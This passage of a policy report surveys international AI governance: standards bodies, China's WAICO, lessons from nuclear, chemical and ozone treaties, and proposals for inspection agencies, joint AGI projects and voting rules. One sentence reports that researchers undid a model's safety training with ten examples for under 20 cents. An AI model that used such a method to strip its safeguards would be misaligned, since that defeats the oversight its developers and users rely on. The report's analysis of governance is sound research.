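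Technical standards are voluntary but can still be influential. The International Organization for Standardization (ISO) and the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC) jointly run the main international committee for AI standards. Its members are national standards bodies, including those of the United States and China. Its best-known standard, ISO/IEC 42001, was published in December 2023 and describes how an organisation should manage AI, for example by assigning responsibilities and assessing risks. Private auditors can certify that companies meet it.

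Governments can give such standards legal force by referring to them in their laws. Under World Trade Organization rules, states must generally base their technical regulations on relevant international standards, unless the standards would be ineffective or inappropriate. A well-written standard on testing frontier models could therefore spread into many countries' laws without a treaty. ISO/IEC 42001 covers the quality of a company's management, so it would not serve this purpose. A certified company could still build a model of any capability, as long as it followed its own procedures.

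### China's new organisation

China proposed the World AI Cooperation Organization (WAICO), with headquarters in Shanghai. Xinhua's *29 countries sign agreement on establishing World AI Cooperation Organization* (2026) reports that 29 countries, including China, Russia, Indonesia, Pakistan and Kazakhstan, signed the founding agreement on 16 July 2026. The UN secretary-general attended the ceremony. None of the 29 belongs to the G7 or the EU, according to The Business Times' *Waico*. Brunei, Iran, Sudan, Togo and Vietnam signed on 31 July, according to Fudan University's *Assistant Foreign Minister Liu Bin Holds Meets with Foreign Representatives* (2026). The total has since reached 38.

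At the start of December, it was unclear whether the WAICO agreement had entered into force. China became the first founding member to ratify it in November, according to EconoTimes' *China Gives First Approval to World AI Cooperation Agreement* (2026), which said that preparations for full operation were continuing. Russia's government accepted the agreement later that month. *Россия стала соучредителем Всемирной организации сотрудничества в области ИИ*, on the Russian business site Klerk.ru, says the agreement entered into force on 26 November, but it gives the same date for the Russian decree accepting the agreement and may have confused the two. Either way, there is little sign that the organisation has begun its work.

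The World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization's aims include widening access to AI technology and promoting safe and ethical AI, according to a notice from RCC, a group of communications authorities in former Soviet states (*World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization Established*, 2026). China wants the organization to focus on practical cooperation and helping developing countries build their own AI capabilities. These aims address a real need, since many countries depend on AI systems they can't build or inspect. None of the reported aims involves inspecting frontier models or limiting their development.

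An opinion article in The Business Times argues that WAICO could shape how countries use AI even without formal authority, although Western observers tend to dismiss it as a show. This is plausible, because if the organisation trained a country's officials and helped it install Chinese models, the country might also adopt Chinese technical standards, which would then be expensive to replace. But such influence would do little to restrain a race between the companies that build the most advanced models.

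### One institution or many?

AI is governed by overlapping international bodies and rules with no single authority above them, which political scientists call a regime complex. Climate policy has one too, with a UN convention, development banks, the G20 and many smaller agreements. The question for AI is whether such an arrangement can work or whether governments should create a central organisation.

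In *Should Artificial Intelligence Governance be Centralised?*, Cihon, Maas and Kemp (2020) drew on the history of other international regimes and found two main arguments for a central body. It would have more political power, for example when AI rules conflicted with trade rules. It would also be more efficient and easier for poorer countries to take part in. A government with three officials working on AI can't follow meetings in Geneva, Strasbourg, Paris and Shanghai, so in practice richer countries write many of the rules.

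The main argument against a central body is that it might be slow and hard to replace. States can take years to negotiate its founding treaty and just as long to amend it, while AI changes within months. If its rules were out of date or one powerful member blocked its decisions, there might be no other body ready to take over. Demanding rules also put states off joining, while weak rules achieve little. The Council of Europe convention suggests that even fairly weak rules do not guarantee quick ratification.

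Other effects depend on how governments design the institution. One is forum shopping, in which a state takes an issue to the body most likely to favour its position. In the 1980s, rich countries moved negotiations on intellectual property rules from a specialised UN agency to trade talks, where they had more bargaining power. A central AI body might prevent this. But forum shopping can also help states get around a deadlock, as when supporters of a ban on anti-personnel mines left stalled UN talks and negotiated a treaty elsewhere in 1997.

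Cihon and his co-authors concluded that a well-designed central body covering a coherent set of issues could be beneficial, but that getting stuck with a bad one might be worse than fragmentation. They expected fragmentation to continue and recommended watching whether the separate bodies would organise themselves or prove inadequate.

Six years later there is evidence for both. The Council of Europe's definition of an AI system is nearly the same as the one the EU took from the OECD, and the EU plans to implement the convention through an existing law. But the UN panel counted more than 40 governance frameworks and ethical guidelines and found them fragmented, inconsistent and rarely tested, according to WAM's *AI moving faster than governments can keep up* (2026). Membership in the newer bodies also follows political divisions, with the United States in the testing network and China in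 WAICO.

Some of this overlap is harmless. Two scientific reports cost more than one, but governments may be more willing to believe two groups that reach the same conclusion separately. The missing powers are a more serious problem, and merging the existing bodies would not supply them. An organisation that combined the UN panel, the testing network and WAICO would still have no right to enter a data centre or stop a training run, because none of the three has those powers.

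The table shows how far the existing bodies perform five functions for frontier models.

| Function | Who performs it now | Position in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Shared evidence | International AI Safety Report, UN panel | Largely filled, but neither can demand company data |
| Standards | ISO and IEC, EU code of practice | Partly filled, with no worldwide limit on dangerous capabilities |
| Monitoring | European Commission, national institutes | Partly filled for released models, almost empty for internal and military ones |
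| Enforcement | European Commission, for the EU market | Empty at the global level |
| Benefit sharing | WAICO, planned training and access to technology | Almost empty, with no duty to share profits or compute |

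## What have earlier treaties on dangerous technologies achieved?

Some treaties on older technologies provide for inspections and penalties, which international AI bodies lack. States have tried to negotiate such agreements since 1946. The treaties' record is mixed, and it is hard to interpret because nobody knows what their members would have done without them.

### What 224 studies found

*International treaties have mostly failed to produce their intended effects* (Hoffman, Baral and colleagues, 2022) combined the statistical research on treaties of all kinds. The researchers searched 11 databases and screened 24,096 records, as Hoffman recounts in *Most existing international treaties do not work, study concludes* (Democracy Without Borders). They kept 224 studies that quantified the effects of multilateral treaties and pooled the results of the 82 that were rigorous and detailed enough.

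The studies measured outcomes as different as trade flows and child labour, so the team made them comparable by converting each result to a Z-statistic, normally the estimated effect divided by its standard error, a measure of uncertainty. If a treaty had no effect, chance would produce a value above 2 or below −2 only about 5 per cent of the time. A high value means the treaty probably had an effect, though it may be small.

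The team found that treaties on trade and finance consistently had their intended effects, but it found no measurable effect overall in the other five fields (the environment, human rights, humanitarian crises, maritime issues and security). Some treaties may have done harm. Poirier and Hoffman's *Most Existing International Treaties Do Not Work* reports that the UN Convention on the Rights of the Child was associated with more child labour. It suggests that repressive governments sign such treaties for diplomatic rewards and face few consequences for ignoring them.

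Outside trade and finance, enforcement was the only design feature associated with better results. Enforcement here means a court, committee or other authority can impose a specific penalty, such as a fine or expulsion. Procedures for complaints, oversight and transparency made no detectable difference. Poirier writes in Nautilus' *Do International Treaties Work?* that trade treaties worked with or without penalties. Treaties negotiated by fewer countries also seemed to do better. Effects were larger when a treaty was signed than after it became law.

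Penalties may deserve less credit than this suggests. A government that already intends to comply has little to fear from them, so treaties with strong enforcement may attract members that would have behaved well anyway. Chaudoin, Hays and Hicks (2016), in *Do We Really Know the WTO Cures Cancer?*, tested how badly such selection effects can mislead researchers. They took 94 statistical analyses of subjects with little or no connection to trade, such as torture and literacy, and added a variable for membership of the World Trade Organization or its predecessor, the General Agreement on Tariffs and Trade (GATT). Membership looked significant in 34 per cent of the analyses, compared with the roughly 10 per cent expected by chance. For example, it seemed to raise life expectancy by about 2 per cent. In the same kind of test, joining a treaty on trade in endangered species seemed to cut infant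 mortality by 8.1 per cent.

Poirier and Hoffman list lower child labour among the largest benefits of the GATT, but selection can produce this kind of result. Selection can also make a treaty look worse than it is, if the governments with the most to hide are keen to sign. Simmons and Hopkins (2005), in *The Constraining Power of International Treaties*, reply that a treaty can attract states that are inclined to comply and still constrain them. The 2022 synthesis is therefore good evidence that many treaties achieve little, but weaker evidence that penalties explain why others succeed. It also doesn't show that inspections are useless, because breaches have to be detected before anyone can punish them.

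### The Baruch Plan

In June 1946, ten months after Hiroshima, the United States offered to give up its monopoly on nuclear weapons. The financier Bernard Baruch presented the plan to the United Nations. An international authority would own or manage the world's uranium mines and every plant that could make material for a bomb. Countries that cheated would face punishment that no member of the Security Council could veto. The United States would give up its bombs once the controls were working.

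The Soviet Union wanted to ban and destroy all nuclear weapons before adding controls, so the Americans would have had to disarm before anyone could check what Soviet laboratories were doing. Baruch's plan would have required the Soviets to open their mines and factories to foreigners while only the Americans had bombs. A UN commission approved Baruch's plan in December by ten votes to none, with the Soviet Union and Poland abstaining, but it couldn't work without Soviet consent. The Soviet Union tested its first bomb in 1949.

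*The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025) reviews 43 works that draw lessons for AI from nuclear history, some of which discuss the failure of the Baruch Plan. Boudreaux and colleagues conclude that the Soviet Union saw the plan as an attempt to make American dominance permanent. Zaidi and Dafoe also blame Cold War tensions, excessive secrecy, concerns about sovereignty and domestic politics. Fairer terms might not have been enough, because Stalin had ordered an urgent bomb programme in August 1945, months before Baruch made his offer. Still, other countries would probably object, as the Soviet Union did, to an AI agreement that let the leading country keep its most capable models until everyone else had accepted inspections.

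### The Non-Proliferation Treaty

The Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT), in force since 1970, is less ambitious. The five countries that had tested nuclear weapons before 1967 may keep them but must pursue disarmament negotiations in good faith. All other members give up nuclear weapons in return for access to peaceful nuclear technology, and admit inspectors from the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA). Each of these countries declares its nuclear material. The inspectors measure it, check the amounts against the country's records, and install seals and cameras that show whether anyone removes any between visits. If the agency's board finds a violation, it can report the country to the UN Security Council, which can impose sanctions unless a permanent member vetoes them.

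Nine countries have nuclear weapons today, and the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty is part of the reason there are not more. The cost of a bomb programme and American promises to defend allies such as West Germany and Japan also helped keep the number down. Supporters of the treaty often cite John F. Kennedy's prediction in 1960 that 10, 15 or 20 nations would have a nuclear capability by the end of 1964. Only five had tested a bomb by that date, but the treaty did not yet exist, so it cannot explain why the prediction was wrong.

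India, Pakistan and Israel never joined the NPT, and all three built nuclear weapons. North Korea joined but announced its withdrawal in 2003, the only country to have withdrawn, and tested a bomb in 2006. *Has the Nuclear Nonproliferation Treaty Limited The Spread of Nuclear Weapons?*, from the Center for Strategic and International Studies, adds that no country has produced nuclear weapons while subject to the treaty and its inspections. Iraq tried to, and inspectors who visited its declared sites missed a large secret programme that came to light only after the 1991 Gulf War. The IAEA then drew up an additional protocol that gives inspectors wider access, but countries can decline to sign it.

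It is uncertain how much of this restraint the treaty caused. CSIS's *Statistically Identifying the NPT’s Effect on Nuclear Proliferation* compares 13 statistical studies, of which six found less proliferation among members and seven found mixed results or no significant relationship. Selection is again the main difficulty. Some countries joined because they did not want a bomb and others because their allies pressed them, but all had reason to claim they had never wanted one.

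Matthew Fuhrmann and Yonatan Lupu tried to correct for this by comparing members with similar non-members, accounting for how likely each was to join. They estimated that a member had a 1.14 per cent chance of pursuing nuclear weapons in a given year, against 6.65 per cent for a non-member. This is probably the best statistical evidence that the treaty works. An unmeasured factor would have to be strong to reverse the result, but governments do hide their nuclear ambitions.

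The treaty is now under strain. In May 2026 its members held their third conference in a row that ended without agreement on a final document. The Arms Control Association's *2026 NPT Review Conference Stymied by Disputes* (2026) reports that the United States insisted on a statement that Iran could never seek nuclear weapons. Iran rejected this and objected that the final draft no longer condemned American and Israeli attacks on nuclear sites that were under IAEA inspection. Outlook India's *UN Nuclear Treaty Conference Ends Without Consensus Amid US-Iran Clash* reports that the United States criticised Iran for refusing inspectors access to the bombed sites. Countries will have less reason to admit inspectors if they conclude that inspections won't protect them from attack.

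Disarmament is also in trouble. The New START treaty, which limited American and Russian arsenals, expired in February (Geo News, *UN nuclear nonproliferation talks fail after four weeks of negotiations*, 2026). Six months after the conference, Khotcholava (*The fault lines that persist six months on*, 2026) still saw divisions over disarmament, non-proliferation and peaceful uses. Despite these disputes, *Is the NPT unraveling?*, a computer analysis of countries' conference statements, shows little evidence that nuclear and non-nuclear states are drifting further apart.

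### Chemical and biological weapons

The Biological Weapons Convention of 1972 and the Chemical Weapons Convention of 1993 each ban an entire class of weapons, but only the chemical convention has an inspectorate.

A country that suspects a breach of the Biological Weapons Convention can complain to the UN Security Council. The Soviet Union, which had a veto there, signed the convention and then secretly ran the largest biological weapons programme in history, employing tens of thousands of people. In 1979 anthrax leaked from a military plant in Sverdlovsk and killed more than 60 people. The Soviet government blamed contaminated meat, and no international inspectors had the right to investigate. Russia's president, Boris Yeltsin, acknowledged the programme in 1992. Negotiators then worked on an inspection system until 2001, when the United States rejected it, arguing that it would not catch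 cheats and would expose commercial and defence secrets.

Members of the Chemical Weapons Convention declare their stockpiles and relevant factories, including private chemical plants, to the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW), which sends inspectors to check them. The inspectors verified the destruction of more than 72,000 tonnes of chemical agents, and the United States destroyed the last of the declared stocks in July 2023. Members must also restrict trade in some chemicals with countries outside the convention, which gave chemical companies a reason to want their governments to join. Any member can demand a short-notice inspection of another, but none did so in the convention's first 25 years.

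Undeclared weapons are harder to deal with. Syria joined the Chemical Weapons Convention in 2013 and gave up its declared stocks, but OPCW investigators later held the Syrian air force responsible for attacks with sarin and chlorine. Member states suspended Syria's voting rights in 2021. Russia had used its veto in the UN Security Council to protect Syria from stronger measures.

The contrast between the two conventions suggests that inspectors help, but other differences could also explain it. States agreed on the chemical convention after the Cold War, when the United States and Russia already wanted to destroy most of their stocks. Biological weapons are also harder to inspect for. An army needs tonnes of nerve agent, whereas someone with a vial of bacteria can grow a stock in an ordinary fermenter and sterilise the equipment before inspectors arrive.

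### The Montreal Protocol

The most successful of these agreements is the Montreal Protocol, which restricts chemicals that damage the ozone layer, the part of the atmosphere that shields the Earth from ultraviolet light. These include chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), once common in refrigerators and spray cans. Governments first agreed on a framework convention in 1985 that set no limits on CFCs, and adopted the Protocol two years later. It originally required rich countries to halve their use of CFCs by the end of the century. Members later tightened it to a full phase-out, and the world has since eliminated about 99 per cent of the ozone-depleting substances it covers. The official scientific assessment of 2022 projected that the ozone layer would return to its 1980 level by about 2040 over most of the world and by about 2066 over the Antarctic.

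Trade restrictions helped bring in reluctant countries. Members may not trade CFCs, or certain products that contain them, with non-members, so a country outside the protocol lost potential customers each time another joined. The economist Scott Barrett argues that this turned a prisoner's dilemma into a game in which each country wants to join once enough others have. The costs of replacing CFCs were a greater obstacle for poorer countries. In 1990 the members created a fund to pay these costs, and they allowed poorer countries about ten more years to comply. China and India joined only after the members agreed to create the fund.

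Once a chemical is on the Montreal Protocol's list, a two-thirds majority can speed up its phase-out, and the decision binds every member without new ratifications. Scientists can also detect some violations by measuring the air. In 2018 they reported unexpected emissions of one CFC. They traced much of the increase to eastern China, and emissions fell after Chinese authorities took action.

The CFC problem was unusually easy to solve. A small number of companies made most CFCs, and DuPont, the largest, could develop substitutes. The United States also expected the health benefits of cutting its own use to be large compared with the costs. A company that stops developing frontier models has no equally profitable substitute, so trade restrictions and payments would have to outweigh much stronger reasons to stay out of an AI agreement.

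### The first Asilomar meeting

In July 1974, a group led by the biochemist Paul Berg asked colleagues around the world to postpone certain experiments with recombinant DNA, and scientists seem to have complied. At a meeting at Asilomar in 1975, biologists replaced this voluntary moratorium with precautions that depended on the risk. The riskier experiments required more secure laboratories and bacteria too weak to survive outside them.

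Scientists who ignored the National Institutes of Health guidelines that followed could lose their grants. This happened to Martin Cline of the University of California, Los Angeles, who tried gene therapy on patients in Italy and Israel in 1980 without his university's approval. Companies did not depend on the grants but generally followed the guidelines voluntarily. Officials began to relax the rules in the late 1970s, as the dangers seemed smaller than scientists had feared.

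The funding rules could not constrain a secret military programme. Around the time of the Asilomar meeting, the Soviet Union was beginning to apply genetic engineering to weapons.

### How far the comparison with AI holds

The table compares nuclear weapons, biological weapons, CFCs and advanced AI on six features that affect how easily governments can control a technology.

| Feature | Nuclear weapons | Biological weapons | CFCs | Advanced AI |
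|---|---|---|---|---|
| Visible, scarce materials | Yes, enriched uranium and plutonium | No | Not scarce, but detectable in the air | Specialised chips for training, nothing comparable for copies |
| Producers | Few states | Many laboratories could make them | Few large companies | Few companies at the frontier |
| Civilian uses of the technology | Power and medicine | Medicine and farming | Cooling and foams | Most of the economy |
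| Private ownership | Mostly state-owned at first | Mixed | Private | Mostly private |
| Copying | Each bomb needs new material | Organisms reproduce cheaply | Each tonne needs manufacturing | Almost free once someone has the weights |
| Speed of change | Years to decades | Uneven | Slow | Months |

Training a frontier model, like enriching uranium, takes a large, expensive facility with equipment that few companies can make. *The Open-Weight Paradox* (Gomes, 2026) cites a 2024 study that found public cloud centres in only 39 countries, 30 of which offered the processors used for AI. But Hatz notes that chips are harder to detect than uranium because they are not radioactive.

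Biological weapons are a closer comparison once a model's weights are public or stolen, because anyone with suitable computers can then make more copies. Changing a copy can also be cheap. Gomes cites an experiment in which researchers undid a model's safety training with only ten examples, for less than 20 cents. An inspector who watched only large training runs would miss such a change.

Civilian use is a greater obstacle to treaties on AI than to treaties on nuclear technology. Most power reactors use uranium enriched to about 5 per cent, while bombs typically need about 90 per cent, so inspectors can measure the difference. AI often has no such physical difference between civilian and harmful uses, since a model that finds security flaws for a software company can also find them for an attacker. Restrictions on AI would also do more economic harm, because far more industries want capable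 AI than enriched uranium.

Private ownership is less of an obstacle to treaties than critics sometimes suggest. Inspectors under the Chemical Weapons Convention visit private chemical plants, and the Montreal Protocol phased out the profitable production of ozone-depleting chemicals. But in both cases, governments could tell companies fairly precisely which chemicals the rules covered.

The speed of AI development is a more serious problem. Negotiations on the Chemical Weapons Convention took more than a decade. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap and colleagues, 2025) cites an estimate that the compute used to train the top models grew 1.5 billion times in 14 years. It recommends that regulators be able to revise compute limits quickly, because better algorithms would make any fixed limit obsolete. The Montreal Protocol's majority votes are a useful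 precedent, but its members revised the limits every few years and did not have to keep up with monthly changes.

### Is the nuclear analogy worth using?

Al Ramiah and colleagues see earlier arms treaties as a model for AI, and draw on both the NPT and the Chemical Weapons Convention in their proposal to halt dangerous training runs. Gomes also favours an international body, with a role similar but not identical to the IAEA's. Critics in Hatz's review respond that AI is a general-purpose technology, while nuclear weapons are a narrow class of arms. They add that software is hard to monitor and that there is no global consensus on AI's dangers like the one on nuclear weapons after Hiroshima. Some also point out that the IAEA has had trouble enforcing its own rules.

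Hatz accepts many of these differences but argues that the analogy is still useful. Nuclear history provides concepts for analysing rivalry between states, such as deterrence, and examples of what to avoid, such as the Baruch Plan. It also shows that governments have seriously considered giving up control of a powerful technology, which makes similar ideas for AI easier to discuss. This is a modest defence, since a proposal to give up control can be worth discussing and still fail, as it did in 1946. Her review included only works that used nuclear history to give advice on AI, so it can't show how many experts reject the comparison altogether.

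The researchers in her review disagree most about verification. Many doubt that inspectors could check AI as reliably as they check nuclear material, while Mauricio Baker thinks verification could become manageable if inspectors focused on chips and governments prepared the methods in advance. Boudreaux and colleagues also see a political obstacle. They argue that the NPT became possible only when the United States and the Soviet Union could each destroy the other and both wanted to keep the bomb from spreading. They think a comparable agreement on AI is unlikely until the major powers agree on what would make AI competition stable and see a benefit in mutual restraint.

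## What should international AI institutions do, and who should run them?

*International AI Institutions* (Maas and Villalobos, 2023), a review of 49 proposals for new bodies, reports that many writers on AI governance want some version of an "IAEA for AI", modelled on the agency that inspects nuclear facilities. But inspection is only one of the jobs an international body could do, and it would do little for a country with no advanced AI to inspect. Once governments know which jobs need doing, they can ask how much power each requires and whom they would trust with it.

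### Eight functions and four bodies

*International Institutions for Advanced AI* (Ho, Barnhart and colleagues, 2023) divides the work of international AI institutions into eight functions. Four concern science and technology: researching safety, building expert consensus, developing frontier AI and widening access to it. The other four concern rules: setting standards, helping countries apply them, monitoring compliance and controlling inputs such as chips.

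The functions international AI institutions need depend on their aim. Governments that only want companies to face similar rules everywhere need standards and help applying them, but not inspectors. Governments that also fear rivals will secretly undercut those rules need monitoring as well, and perhaps limits on who can buy chips.

Ho and colleagues, who include Bengio, Dafoe and staff from Google DeepMind and OpenAI, group the functions into four institutional models. They don't claim this grouping is the best, and they leave open whether governments should create new bodies or adapt existing ones.

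A Commission on Frontier AI would bring together experts to assess the opportunities and risks of advanced AI. Its main precedent is the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC). Scientists and government representatives approve the IPCC's key documents line by line, but no change may contradict the underlying scientific report. Ho and colleagues worried that governments would politicise the commission and that it would have too little research to work with. A recent IPCC assessment drew on 14,000 papers, and there was no comparable body of research on the risks of advanced AI. A broad membership would make the commission more legitimate but could stop it from agreeing on anything meaningful, so they thought less formal panels might respond faster. Governments have since tried both approaches, with the International AI Safety Report and the UN's scientific panel. Maas and Villalobos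 add that researchers who study digital technologies often can't get the data they need. Climate scientists can measure the atmosphere themselves, but much of the evidence about a frontier model belongs to the company that built it.

An Advanced AI Governance Organisation would set international safety standards, help countries adopt them and possibly monitor compliance. Its precedents vary in how closely they monitor their members. Under the Paris Agreement on climate change, states report on themselves. The International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO) and the Financial Action Task Force (FATF), which combats money laundering, check whether governments have adopted good rules. The IAEA sends inspectors to nuclear sites. Ho and colleagues expect three problems: international standards usually take a long time to write, states may see little reason to join, and it is hard to decide which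 systems the standards should cover. Billions of people already use AI, and a model at the frontier one year may be outdated and widely available the next.

A Frontier AI Collaborative would buy, commission or develop advanced AI for countries that the market serves badly. For example, a health ministry might need a model that works in a language with too few speakers to interest a company. One precedent is Gavi, a partnership that negotiates bulk purchases of vaccines for poor countries. Another is the IAEA's bank of reactor fuel, which a country can draw on if its normal supply fails. The collaborative could also use its models defensively, for example to find security flaws in power grids. Ho and colleagues concede that access alone may achieve little where people lack infrastructure and training, so other kinds of aid might do more good. They also see a danger in spreading powerful general-purpose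 models, since a model good enough to defend a power grid could probably help someone attack it.

An AI Safety Project would give leading researchers large amounts of compute and access to companies' models to make advanced AI more reliable and harder to misuse. It would resemble CERN, the European particle physics laboratory, or the ITER fusion experiment. A shared project makes sense because safety methods benefit everyone, so each country has a reason to let others pay for the research. But the project could draw researchers away from the companies, where they can influence systems during development. Companies may also refuse access to their models because outsiders could copy them.

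Ho and colleagues suggest letting researchers hold posts at both a company and the project. They add that much of the work doesn't need the newest models. Outsiders can develop tests through ordinary online access, and people who study a model's inner workings need its weights, but an older model may be enough. This is a good answer for general methods but a weaker one for problems that appear only in the most capable systems.

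Maas and Villalobos sort proposed institutions into seven types, which overlap with these four bodies.

| Type of institution | Closest match in Ho and colleagues |
|---|---|
| Building scientific consensus | Commission on Frontier AI |
| Building political consensus and setting norms | Governance Organisation, in part |
| Coordinating policy and regulation | Governance Organisation |
| Enforcing standards or restrictions | Governance Organisation, if it monitors compliance |
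| Stabilisation and emergency response | None |
| Joint research | AI Safety Project |
| Distributing benefits or access | Frontier AI Collaborative |

The missing type, emergency response, looks more important since the Hugging Face attack of July 2026. One proposal in the review, by Gutierrez, comes close to providing it. A permanent secretariat would issue "red notice" alerts about dangerous systems, as Interpol does about wanted people, and developers could contest an alert before an arbitration board.

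### Certifying countries instead of companies

*International Governance of Civilian AI* (Trager, Harack and colleagues, 2023) proposes an International AI Organization (IAIO) that would certify countries instead of licensing AI developers. A global regulator that licensed every developer would need a huge staff and access to commercial secrets. The plan is modelled on the bodies that oversee civil aviation, shipping and efforts against money laundering, according to *Proposing an International Governance Regime for Civilian AI*, a summary from the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI).

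The International AI Organisation (IAIO) would set standards for how governments should regulate AI. Each government would license and inspect its own companies, and the IAIO would check whether that government's laws met the standards and whether it enforced them. Countries that failed this check would lose trade, because certified countries would ban imports of goods whose supply chains include AI from uncertified countries.

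Suppose a carmaker in one country designs its brakes with an AI model from an uncertified country. Certified countries would refuse the cars, so the carmaker would have a reason to switch to another model even if its own government didn't care about AI safety. In the basic version of the plan, each participating country decides whether to restrict trade. A stronger version requires a country to write the restrictions into law before it can receive a certificate. Each new member would then enlarge the market closed to outsiders.

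The arrangement protects secrets better than international inspections would, because each government inspects only its own companies. Countries without the necessary experts could ask the IAIO to do the monitoring for them.

The import ban would be hard to enforce, though, because a brake designed with a forbidden model looks like any other brake, and a customs officer can't tell which model wrote a piece of software. The IAIO also can't judge a country by its laws alone, because a government can pass an excellent law and then overlook breaches by its most valuable company.

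Trade penalties also work best against small countries. States can ban a country's airlines over poor safety oversight because they can do without its flights. If the United States failed its assessment, other countries would have to give up American AI and the many products made with it, and few would do so. Certification could therefore stop a developer from escaping to a country with lax rules, but it is a weak way to restrain the countries that produce most frontier models.

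The plan also covers only civilian AI, so it excludes anything a state builds under its direct authority for sensitive purposes such as defence or intelligence. A government that disliked the standards could move its most advanced project into a military programme. Trager and colleagues could reasonably answer that civilian rules are easier to agree on than arms control.

### How much authority should an institution have?

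Dafoe describes four levels of authority that states could give a third party. Suppose states have agreed on a limit for large training runs and a company in one country exceeds it.

At the lowest grade, an international safety agency would only write the standard. Everyone would know that the company had broken it, but individual governments would decide whether and how to respond. Dafoe thinks such an agency is feasible and almost certainly worth creating, because states can't keep an agreement unless they agree on what counts as keeping it.

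A stronger agency would also investigate the training run and rule on whether it was a violation. It could then authorise other states to impose sanctions, as the World Trade Organization does in trade disputes. The IAIO would have about this much power, since it would judge countries but leave the punishment to their trading partners.

An institution with the next grade of authority could stop the training run. It would need a means of coercion that works even against a great power, such as the ability to switch off chips remotely. One early proposal in Maas and Villalobos's review, for a UN-backed agency to control AI, describes the agency as functionally equivalent to a world government. Another relies on the UN Security Council to authorise force in extreme cases, but the United States and China could each veto action against themselves.

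In the strongest version, the institution would hold the dangerous technology itself. Dafoe calls this the "Atomic Development Authority" model, after the body proposed in the Baruch Plan. An AI equivalent would have a monopoly on the most advanced systems and be sufficiently independent of the great powers.

Giving an international institution more authority makes it harder for countries to cheat, but it also increases the harm the institution can do. If an agency only writes standards, governments can ignore the bad ones, but nobody could ignore an institution that had the world's only superintelligent system.

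### One project to build the most advanced AI

In 2023, Jason Hausenloy, Andrea Miotti and Claire Dennis proposed a Multinational AGI Consortium (MAGIC), which would be the only organisation in the world allowed to develop advanced AI. Its members would ban such work everywhere else and share the benefits of the consortium's advanced systems. Companies could continue to build narrower systems.

In 2025, William MacAskill and Rose Hadshar suggested a more commercial model that drew on Intelsat, the international organisation that built the first global communications satellite system. The United States led Intelsat, and other countries accepted this because they shared in the ownership and the service. The Soviet Union stayed out and set up a rival organisation.

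A joint project is attractive mainly because its members would no longer have to race one another. They could delay a system for six months of tests without losing customers or military advantage to each other. They could also pool their safety researchers, who are scarce. Ho and colleagues argue more cautiously for their collaborative, suggesting that a capable and neutral coalition could make it less dangerous for a state to fall behind.

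The value of a joint project depends on whether rival projects are banned. Without a ban, a joint project would be one more competitor, and in the race model of Armstrong and colleagues, extra competitors usually increase the danger. An effective ban would already solve much of the problem, so the project would then mainly give states access to the benefits of advanced AI. That access might persuade them to keep the ban in place.

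Critics object that a single project concentrates power. A thief, a disloyal director or a hostile government would have to take over only one organisation to control the world's most capable systems. The country hosting the data centres could also send its army to seize them. If the staff made a serious technical mistake, there would be no independent team at the same level to notice it. A monopoly would also be difficult to reverse, because the people best able to build an alternative would either work for the project or be banned from building one.

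However, a few companies in two countries already control frontier AI, and either government might take over its own companies' work. A joint project with divided control would put the technology in fewer places than separate national projects would, but it would give more countries a say in how the technology is used. This is an advantage only if control stays divided once the systems become valuable enough to fight over.

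Dafoe accepts that safety may require centralised control over AI development, or extensive surveillance with the power to shut projects down, though he thinks cooperation among several powers might be enough. He describes security and autonomy as essential principles that are in tension, and asks which arrangements would provide stability while infringing least on freedom. By that test, governments should try standards, monitoring and sanctions before a monopoly on AI development. A joint project to research safety carries much less risk than a monopoly, because it doesn't have to own the most capable systems.

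### One state, one vote?

Every institution above the lowest grade must decide cases its members disagree on. A voting rule can make decisions fairer, faster or more acceptable to powerful states, but improving one of these often worsens another.

The table shows how some simple rules would divide power. The weighted votes are based on the UN panel's figures for each country's share of AI supercomputing power.

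| Voting rule | United States | China | All other states | Who decides |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One state, one vote, with 193 members | 0.5% | 0.5% | 99% | The other states can outvote both |
| Votes weighted by computing power, simple majority | 75% | 15% | 10% | The United States alone |
| Votes weighted by computing power, 90 per cent needed | 75% | 15% | 10% | The United States and China, if they agree |

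Giving each state one vote treats people unequally, since a country of 10,000 people has as much say as one of a billion. It also produces decisions that the most important countries can ignore. For example, the UN General Assembly appointed its AI panel over American opposition, but a similar majority could not make an American company stop a training run.

Weighted votes give powerful states a reason to join, but they can also let one state block decisions alone. At the International Monetary Fund, where votes depend mainly on financial contributions, the United States has about 16.5 per cent of the votes, and the most important decisions need 85 per cent. If an AI institution weighted votes by compute, a country could also gain votes by building more data centres, which would reward the race that the institution was supposed to slow. A cap on each member's share would help, like the 40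 per cent limit in Intelsat's permanent agreement of 1973. The United States had about 61 per cent of the votes when Intelsat began in 1964.

A small council can act faster than a full assembly. The IAEA's Board of Governors has 35 members, including those most advanced in nuclear technology and others elected to represent the world's regions. According to Maas and Villalobos, the legal scholar Simon Chesterman proposes that an AI agency copy this arrangement, with a board providing continuous oversight between annual meetings of all members. Gutierrez instead proposes that a forum of all member states decide by supermajority.

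An institution can also use different rules for different decisions. A council advised by engineers could revise compute limits within weeks. Sanctions could require a large majority of states, excluding the accused, so that no country could veto sanctions against itself. Under the Montreal Protocol, a two-thirds majority can tighten limits if it includes a majority of both the richer and the poorer countries. An AI body could similarly require majorities among countries with frontier developers and among those without. This would protect both groups but also let either one block action.

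Even fair votes between governments may leave out the people their decisions affect. Tallberg, Erman and colleagues (2023), in *The Global Governance of Artificial Intelligence*, distinguish the fairness of a procedure from the fairness of its results. A council could consult everyone and still let a few countries keep all the gains, or it could share the gains generously while giving most people no say. Tallberg and colleagues also argue that giving affected people a say, through open consultation or representatives, matters for democratic legitimacy. Open consultation alone would be a weak safeguard for a body that authorises dangerous projects, because officials could listen to objections and proceed anyway.

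### What place should companies have?

An AI institution needs companies because they own the models it would need to study and employ many of the people who understand those models. But Tallberg and colleagues point out that large technology firms also have the money and expertise to push for the rules they prefer. Civil society groups have far less of both, so inviting both to the same meeting wouldn't give them equal influence.

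Hundreds of companies belong to the International Telecommunication Union, a UN agency, and help write technical standards, but only states vote at its governing conferences. Rumman Chowdhury, who co-wrote the four-institution plan, has also proposed a global body on generative AI with a similar division of roles. Companies would advise the body, but it would make binding decisions independently and could halt the use of a model.

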